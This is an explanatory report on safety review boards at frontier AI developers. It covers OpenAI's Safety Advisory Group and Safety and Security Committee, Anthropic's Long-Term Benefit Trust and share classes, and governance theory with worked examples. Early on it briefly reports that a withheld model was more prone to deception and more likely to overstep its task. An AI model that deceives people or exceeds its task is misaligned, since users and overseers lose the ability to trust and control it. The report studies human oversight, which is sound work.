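# Safety Review Boards at Frontier AI Developers: Reporting Lines, Independence and Confidentiality

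## What a safety review board is and whom it can answer to

A safety review board is a standing body that examines whether an organisation's dangerous work is safe enough to continue, and reports to someone who can act on its findings. Nuclear plant operators, oil companies, aircraft makers, space agencies and the sponsors of medical trials have used such boards for decades. They are newer at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The boards go by many names, including committee, council, panel and trust. A board's reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom it may bring its findings directly, is a better guide to what it can do than its name.

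### A launch decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported that evening in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news broke a day before DevDay, a company event. Jackson treats the decision as the company's and names no committee behind it.

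OpenAI has published its procedure for such decisions in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the 2025 version, staff run automated tests before a launch and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, which decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper study, which can include tests by outside specialists. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Poor alignment results would matter here, because one argument OpenAI can make for releasing a model is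 that it has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.

The group only advises, so none of those findings stops a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may make it without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of directors can review the decision and demand information about it, and the full board can reverse it, though the board does not examine the concern as closely as the group does.

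Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should be making that decision because of the commercial pressure involved. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and competitors further behind have a strong incentive to release what they have. He wants governments to assess models before release. Even if governments had the final say, somebody inside the company would still have to notice the problem and report it to the right person.

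### Types of board

A company's board of directors has ultimate legal authority over the company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors are part-time, and they assign subjects that need closer attention to a committee of board members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, is now a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

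An executive committee consists of managers and answers to the chief executive or another senior manager. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks the chair, who decides when the group cannot reach a decision. Members of such a committee know the company's work first-hand, but they depend for reappointment on the person whose plans they may have to criticise.

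Managers can also invite outside experts to form an advisory panel. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of security specialists. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described it as an advisory group working with the company's own teams. OpenAI said the members would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. Outside members of such a panel have no careers at the company to protect, but the managers who convened them decide what to do with their advice.

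A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property or rights, such as votes in a company, and must use them for other people's benefit or for a stated purpose. The outside trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the company's directors, who oversee the chief executive. The trust influences the company through these elections and leaves decisions about individual launches to the directors.

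A statutory board is created by legislation, which sets its membership, powers and reporting duties. The US Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel reports to both Congress and the head of NASA, and a manager who dislikes its findings cannot dissolve it.

| Type of board | Members | Reporting line | Who can end or reshape it |
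|---|---|---|---|
| Executive committee | Managers | Chief executive or another senior manager | The same manager |
| Outside advisory panel | Invited experts | Usually the managers who invited them | Those managers |
| Board committee | Some of the directors | Full board of directors | Full board |
| Board of directors | Directors | Shareholders, or whoever else holds the votes | The same voters |
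| Trust | Trustees | Set by the trust's founding document | Whoever that document names |
| Statutory board | People appointed under the statute | Minister, legislature or both | The legislature, and in part whoever controls appointments and money |

One company can have several safety review boards at once, and staff may not know which to approach. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they wrote, all of them "hold oversight responsibility for safety". The chief executive or his delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, whereas members of the SSC are directors and can take a complaint to the rest of the board.

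### Inquiries, regulators and hired testers

Unlike a standing board, a one-off inquiry examines a single event or question, delivers its report and disbands, so it can't check later what happened to its recommendations. The SSC has done both kinds of work. It began in 2024 with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards and then became a permanent oversight committee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

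A regulator is a public authority with legal power over companies, whether or not they consent. In the United States, government involvement in AI launches has so far been looser than regulation. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) relays reporting that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 while American officials reviewed the security risks, and that the White House cleared the launch in July. A month later, Axios still described the federal review process as voluntary, with its details unpublished.

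Developers also hire or invite outside organisations to test a particular model. These testers may be more independent than the developer's employees, but they see only what the developer shows them, and only while the arrangement lasts. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings them in when it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme that followed in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive.

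### Duties and rules

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit instead of one's own. Directors and senior officers owe this duty to their company and its shareholders. American courts divide it into a duty of care, which includes informing themselves properly before making decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting their own interests first. Trustees owe their duty to the beneficiaries or the purpose of the trust. A member of an outside advisory panel usually owes the company only what a contract requires, which is often confidentiality.

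Directors of an ordinary company can justify a costly safety delay by arguing that an accident would hurt the business, but this argument is weaker when the harm would fall mostly on strangers. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This gives directors legal room to choose safety over profit, but the public cannot force them to, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests. OpenAI went somewhat further when it turned its business into a PBC in 2025, promising the attorneys general of California and Delaware that decisions on safety and security would come before financial considerations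 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

Review boards at AI companies mostly apply a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate standards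 of protection.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced after tests on a model called Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. A review board exists to judge questions such as whether a slowdown satisfies a rule that refers to a halt. The answer here depends on what standards OpenAI had specified by then and how good they were.

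A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training models that became too capable for it to control, according to Axios. Legislation now limits this freedom slightly. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits to showing the SSC and the board of its Irish subsidiary any material changes, and to publishing its reasons within 30 days.

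### Four questions to ask of any board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, put five questions to a company that wants to set up such a body: what its responsibilities should be, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should decide and whether its decisions should bind, and what resources it needs. Someone judging an existing board needs a slightly different list:

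1. What information reaches it?
2. What can it do?
3. Who can remove its members, or starve it of money and staff?
4. Who hears its findings?

Information matters first because a board can act only on what it knows. The Safety Advisory Group receives the test reports themselves. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership briefs the SSC on major releases and that the SSC has regular contact with the safety teams. The SSC can also require reports from leadership, but this power helps only if it suspects there is something to ask about. A board that hears only from managers may never learn of a concern they have already discounted.

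A board's powers can range from giving advice to binding authority, the power to stop or change an action. Descriptions of the same board can differ. O'Brien reported that the SSC has the authority to halt releases, while its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told him that it can "request delays" until the company has met certain conditions. A press interview is not enough to establish whether the committee can issue orders or only requests.

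A board can keep all its formal powers but lose the staff it needs to use them. Part-time directors in particular rely on staff to run tests and read the results. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Either way, the decision about the team was up to managers. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff".

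A board's findings may go to one executive or to the whole public. Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive material. It also publishes test results for major launches but may redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. An official told Axios that the White House learned of the Astra delay in August because OpenAI chose to tell it.

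### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a reporting line or a veto should matter and what might make it fail, but it can't prove that any real board works. Charters, statutes and safety frameworks establish what a board may do and what others must tell it, but they are weak evidence about practice. OpenAI's framework, for example, identifies who could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra but not who did. Evidence about practice has to come from observed conduct, such as delayed launches, resignations and published dissents. The record at AI companies is short, and the companies control much of what becomes public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written as he took a seat on the SSC, Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a demanding standard when a committee's proceedings are confidential.

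Older industries have longer records, including accidents that happened while a board was in place, and official investigators have often examined the files afterwards. These records are hard to apply to AI because a reactor design changes far more slowly than an AI model. Experiments and statistical studies can isolate a single feature, such as whether reviewers judge differently when the people under review pay them. But their subjects are usually auditors, inspectors or volunteers, whose decisions are smaller and far more frequent than the decision to release a frontier model.

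## Theories of authority, information and independence

### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to make a decision often doesn't control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, for example, but the top executives may dominate those directors and may in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in information.

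Their model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's management. They can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look alike, and each side knows that at least one would be very bad for it, so neither would choose blindly. Both can investigate. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does the same with probability e. The principal would earn a profit B from her favourite project, while the agent has a favourite of his own that would bring him better career prospects or less work. If his favourite goes ahead, her expected profit is αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests match hers.

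Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, for instance, the principal's choice prevails 20% of the time and nothing happens 8% of the time. The agent's choice prevails the other 72% of the time, even though the principal could overrule him in every case.

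The principal chooses how hard to investigate, and she does less when she trusts the agent, oversees many agents at once, or faces an urgent decision. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. Part-time directors who first hear about an AI model shortly before its launch are in a similar position. But investigating can also discourage the agent, who puts less work into finding good projects when he expects the principal to overrule him. A safety board may not mind if this means fewer new products at an AI developer, but it should be concerned that the company's own safety teams could also put in less effort.

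The rubber-stamping result rests on the basic model's assumption that even the agent's self-serving project leaves the principal no worse off than doing nothing, which doesn't fit dangerous technology well. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one project would cause her a loss. If the agent has evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A safety board can likewise extract information by vetoing every launch that lacks evidence of safety. This works only as far as the board can check the evidence, and it delays safe models when their developers can't prove the models' safety.

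Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority exists only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On this view, a chief executive who gives an internal committee a veto can take it back. Rights that come from a statute or a class of shares are more secure.

### Friendly boards

A board that wants to investigate usually needs help from the managers it oversees, and they may not want to give it. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, study directors who both advise a chief executive and monitor him. They start from four assumptions:

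- The chief executive dislikes monitoring because he values control.
- He likes advice, because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the choice to him.
- Directors do both jobs better when they have more information.
- They depend on him for much of that information.

In the model, the chief executive first decides whether to tell the board what he knows about the company's options. The board then decides how hard to monitor him, meaning how likely it is to take over the choice of project. Directors who are more independent find monitoring easier, so they monitor more. The board is also more willing to step in when it has his information, because it can then choose a project well.

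Let V₀ be the average squared error in the choice of project when the chief executive decides without informed advice, and V₁ the smaller error when he has it. Let K be the value he places on keeping control, and I the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the board what he knows raises the chance that it takes over by I × V₁. He tells it if:

(V₀ − V₁) + (I × V₁) × V₁ ≥ (I × V₁) × K

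The first term is his gain from better advice. The second is his gain from having a better-informed board if it takes over. The right-hand side is the extra risk of losing control, multiplied by what control is worth to him. If K is no larger than V₁, he always talks. Otherwise he stops talking once the board's independence exceeds (V₀ − V₁) / (V₁(K − V₁)). The more he values control, the lower this threshold is. If the threshold is above 1, he talks even to a fully independent board.

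Shareholders may therefore do best with a board that is somewhat friendly to management. Another solution is to give advising and supervising to separate boards, as companies do in Germany, where a management board runs the business and a supervisory board oversees it. In the model, the chief executive then tells his advisers everything. If he values control highly, he tells the supervisors nothing, so they lose no information by being fully independent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its committee of directors form a roughly similar pair, though the directors can demand information about the group's decisions.

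It is unclear how well this model applies to safety boards. Adams and Ferreira judge boards by their value to shareholders, whereas a safety board is supposed to protect strangers too. A chief executive may also have little use for a safety board's advice, in which case the first term above is small and he has less reason to be candid than he would with ordinary directors. But disclosure is voluntary in the model. Adams and Ferreira leave out contracts that punish silence because part-time directors may not know what information they need. A rule that sends every test report to the board would partly solve this problem. They conclude that greater independence is not enough to improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

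### Design choices for an AI board

The five design choices of Schuett and colleagues run into the same tension between independence and information.

| Design choice | Main options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, hear whistleblowers | Other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board |
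| Legal structure | A separate legal entity, or a team or committee inside the company | Outsiders are more independent, insiders learn more |
| Membership | The company, a special formation committee or existing members choose new ones, who serve full-time or part-time | Few qualified people are free to work full-time |
| Decision-making | Voting rules, power to call meetings, advisory or enforceable decisions | Companies resist giving up power |
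| Resources | Money from the company, directly or through a trust, or from philanthropists; information from managers or the board's own enquiries; outside experts | Whoever pays can apply pressure |

Even a decision that binds the company on paper may be hard to enforce. A company that breaks a contract with an outside board will typically owe compensation, but the board can't make it obey. Rights attached to a special class of shares, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, are usually enforceable. Rules on voting and meetings also matter, because a board that needs a large majority to object will tend to let things pass, and one that can meet only when the company asks may miss an emergency.

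Hearing from whistleblowers would give a board information that management has not filtered. For example, an engineer might find a severe flaw in a model, but the research lead might want to release it anyway and threaten to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could report the flaw to the board, which could inform the directors. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. Employees would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member would need relevant experience.

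### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Many companies organise risk management in three layers. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this scheme to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, which can include risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges them. Both belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors. Outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

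The three lines model probably dates from around 2000 and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised its statement of the model in July 2026 but kept the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

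Critics say that people in the first line have incentives to put profit ahead of caution, and that the second line is often too close to them or lacks the expertise to challenge them. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Several layers of control can create a false sense of security, because the people in each can assume that another is in charge. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but doesn't think they justify rejecting the model.

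The third line addresses the directors' information problem most directly. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that part-time directors rely on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report, for example by warning that its method is flawed. Auditors could look for dangers that nobody has tested for, sit in when staff discuss test results, and check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could contact them. He cites OpenAI's directors, who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them, but adds that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

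Schuett acknowledges that audits have several drawbacks. They annoy people and take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over formally independent auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, including the committees that approve releases. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Governance audits are cheaper and their results stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues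 cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. They favour mixed teams, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides who may see the most sensitive material. As of December 2025, they saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

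### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how information and power combine. Suppose that a model is dangerous and its developer plans to release it. The chance that a board stops the release is the product of three probabilities:

P(stop) = P(someone tells the board) × P(the board recognises the danger, once told) × P(the board can and will act, once it recognises the danger)

The figures below are hypothetical. The first board can only advise, so its third probability is the chance that it speaks up and managers take its advice. The second can veto a launch but relies on short briefings from managers.

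| | Told | Recognises the danger | Can and will act | Stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed advisory board | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Poorly informed board with a veto | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 16% |

The advisory board stops more than twice as many dangerous releases as the veto board, even though managers ignore half its warnings. It would stop fewer only if less than 22.5% of its warnings succeeded. Adding a second board that relied on the veto board's briefings would help only a little, because no number of such boards could stop more than the 30% of dangerous releases that they hear about.

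A board with both good information and a veto would stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. But if Adams and Ferreira are right, managers may tell the advisory board less once it has a veto. The veto would still help as long as the chance of the board being told stayed above 50%, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 gives the original 36%. Internal auditors or a legal duty to report could help keep the chance above that level.

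The formula leaves out some effects of a veto. Managers who expect a refusal may fix or drop a model before the board sees it. If a launch requires convincing evidence of safety, withholding information no longer gets a dangerous model released. The formula also doesn't count safe releases that a board wrongly blocks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better board.

### Boards as cover

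Some critics worry that a board mainly shields managers from criticism of decisions they have already made. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how this could happen without any bad faith. An uninformed board approves what managers propose, and outsiders mistake that approval for a second opinion. Schuett mentions a related concern that the appearance of a financial audit may matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the audit's substance.

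A weak board could then be worse than none. Suppose that other checks, such as worried employees, journalists and regulators, would stop 30% of dangerous releases, and that they succeed or fail independently of the board. Adding the poorly informed veto board from the example raises the total to about 41%. But if the board reassures everyone else so much that the other checks stop only 15%, the total falls to about 29%, slightly less than with no board. The advisory board doesn't carry this risk, because it stops 36% on its own, more than the other checks would stop without a board.

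Defenders can reply that this is an argument against weak boards, and that the remedy is to give them information and powers. Schuett answers objections to internal audit similarly, arguing that developers should know its limits and work on them, partly by adding outside auditors, who are harder for managers to capture. A board can also make itself less useful as cover by examining a model before managers commit to a launch date and by publishing its disagreements, because its approval means something only if it could have said no in public. This reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on outsiders being able to tell an effective board from one that exists for show, and a company that wants cover has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

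### The size of the effects

The number of launches a board has vetoed doesn't establish whether it has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they note that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be overruled. A board that has never blocked a launch may approve whatever it is given, or managers may take it so seriously that they submit only models they expect it to approve.

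Comparing companies is also difficult. In their survey of research on corporate boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach note that a board's membership and actions are interrelated, so many studies capture how companies choose directors as well as the effect those directors have. For example, a company might appoint more independent directors because it is already in trouble, which would make independence look harmful. The three lines of defence have also spread widely without much evidence. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether they reduce risk, and noted that researchers can't feasibly run randomised trials on how whole companies are organised.

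The theories therefore identify which quantities matter but not how large they are. These include how much less a chief executive would tell a strict safety board than a friendly one, and how often managers would follow advice to give up a launch. If managers followed such advice a fifth of the time instead of half, the poorly informed board with a veto would be the better of the two. Experiments with auditors and surveys of experts can narrow down some of these quantities.

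## The written powers of safety bodies at frontier developers

A company's governing documents partly establish how much power and information its safety board has. OpenAI's main document dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. Anthropic disclosed much more about its structure in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

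### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a signed memorandum of understanding with 28 clauses.

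The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, although it owns only 26% of the equity (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). While it holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares with votes on directors, so investors can't buy control without the foundation's consent.

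The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, not the company's. Its powers come partly from a September 2024 resolution by the foundation's directors, which put it in charge of overseeing safety and security when OpenAI develops and releases models. The memorandum requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It also confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

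This last power lets the SSC do more than check whether the company has followed its own rules. Suppose a new model often deceives its users but isn't capable enough to reach any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive could approve the launch without breaking the framework, but the SSC could still stop it. The committee could also intervene if it thought OpenAI had set a threshold too high. Kolter's remark that the SSC can "request delays" therefore understates its written power, which is binding.

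It is less clear how the approval right works from day to day. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice", but outsiders know little about that practice. OpenAI might need approval before every launch, or launches might go ahead unless the SSC objects. The contract should settle this. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish them, the 2024 resolution, or a separate agreement on staff and resources.

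The foundation's board could also weaken the SSC, whose authority it granted by resolution. The memorandum doesn't forbid the board to change that authority. The board must tell the attorney general about any material change in advance, but the clause sets no minimum notice period. By contrast, the foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a reduction in its own rights as the Class N shareholder. An incomplete notice doesn't count, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense.

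The notice clauses in OpenAI's memorandum with the attorney general don't give him a veto. To block a change, he would have to use his general powers over charities or argue that OpenAI had breached the memorandum. A court in San Francisco would hear the dispute. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

### The SSC's information, duties and staff

The chair of the SSC must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

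These rights partly solve the problem that Adams and Ferreira describe, in which a chief executive tells an independent board less. Managers can't give a safety report to the company's directors and keep it from the chair. They could still keep it from both, because the chair's right covers only what the company's board receives, not the underlying test results. The SSC could learn of those results through its own contact with OpenAI's safety teams, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee that contact.

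Other members of the SSC may sit on both boards. The memorandum required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more foundation director serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano took such a seat in September 2026, shortly before the deadline, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

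The memorandum's main safeguard against this danger is a legal duty on the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The directors of an ordinary PBC have to balance the two, so OpenAI's duty is unusually strong, but it still leaves room for judgement. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who believes that an early launch would serve that mission can vote for it. Directors can also disagree about whether an issue concerns safety.

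Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

The memorandum also requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the services it reasonably needs to support its mission, which can include research, AI models and the help of company employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. This makes it harder for managers to deprive the SSC of resources. However, the right to these services belongs to the foundation, so the SSC needs the foundation board's support to use it. Employees on loan would still depend on the company for their pay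 and careers, which might discourage them from reporting bad news.

California's attorney general can follow this through regular meetings. Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The clause on these meetings doesn't mention the SSC, although the attorney general could presumably ask to meet its members.

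Delaware's announcement lists most of the same commitments and describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker". It is a less detailed press release that omits the approval contract and the meeting schedule. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the nonprofit's control better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. But she cautions that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

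### Anthropic's shares and trustees

Companies that want to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus describing their business and who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

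- **Class A** is for the public and carries one vote per share.
- **Class N** belongs mainly to business partners and has no votes, unlike the OpenAI shares with the same name.
- **Class T** belongs to the LTBT and elects a majority of the directors.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- **Class E** is for employees other than the founders, who can vote only on certain matters.

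The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders therefore win any such vote when they agree, including the election of every director the LTBT doesn't choose. The share pays no dividends, and their voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Their majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

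Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can appoint and remove the directors in four of them. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

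The trust has five trustees' seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and may hold no financial stake in Anthropic. Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and in July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). This selection method keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it makes the first appointments especially important, and Anthropic's founders were involved in those. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

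The trustees' expertise is another concern. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not like an AI safety body. Safety expertise matters more when the trustees have to judge a technical argument about risk, as Anthropic's safety framework sometimes requires, than when they choose directors.

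A trust with the legal right to choose most of a board can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym, works out who held each seat shortly before the company went public. The trust had filled three of its four seats. One director had resigned in May, and by early October the trustees hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors therefore couldn't have outvoted the chief executive if the other two shareholder-chosen directors had supported him, even though the trust kept its legal right to a majority.

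### Who can overrule or enforce the trust

Before October 2026, the founding agreement of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was secret, so critics didn't know how easily shareholders could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't publicly shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the agreement as still letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, and the trust to take control only then.

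Employees might side with the trust in a dispute about safety. But many employees of a company like Anthropic own shares in it, and a long delay could cost them money. They also work for the managers whose plan the trust would oppose. The requirement makes it harder for the founders to act alone, but it doesn't give the decision to anyone independent of the company.

Sharma (2026), who advises international bodies on AI standards, read the proposed charter and the trust agreement and describes a further limit in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The charter gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board but adds extra approval requirements for one seat. If that seat needs other people's approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

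The trust agreement also limits who can sue if somebody violates it. The trustees with voting rights, the company and the holder of the founders' share can all sue. Other shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes, must have held them for at least a year, and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. The relevant votes exclude the founders' share, so this threshold is about 5% of all votes on general matters. That is still far more than ordinary investors could buy, and somebody who first bought shares on the opening day in November 2026 couldn't qualify until November 2027.

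Sharma stresses that this rule covers only enforcement of the trust and leaves shareholders with other remedies. But if the trustees, managers and founders all agreed to ignore a term of the agreement, only a very large shareholder could challenge them under it. OpenAI, by contrast, made its memorandum with a public official, who has no shares in the company and can take a dispute to court on behalf of the people of California.

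### Who decides on risk at Anthropic

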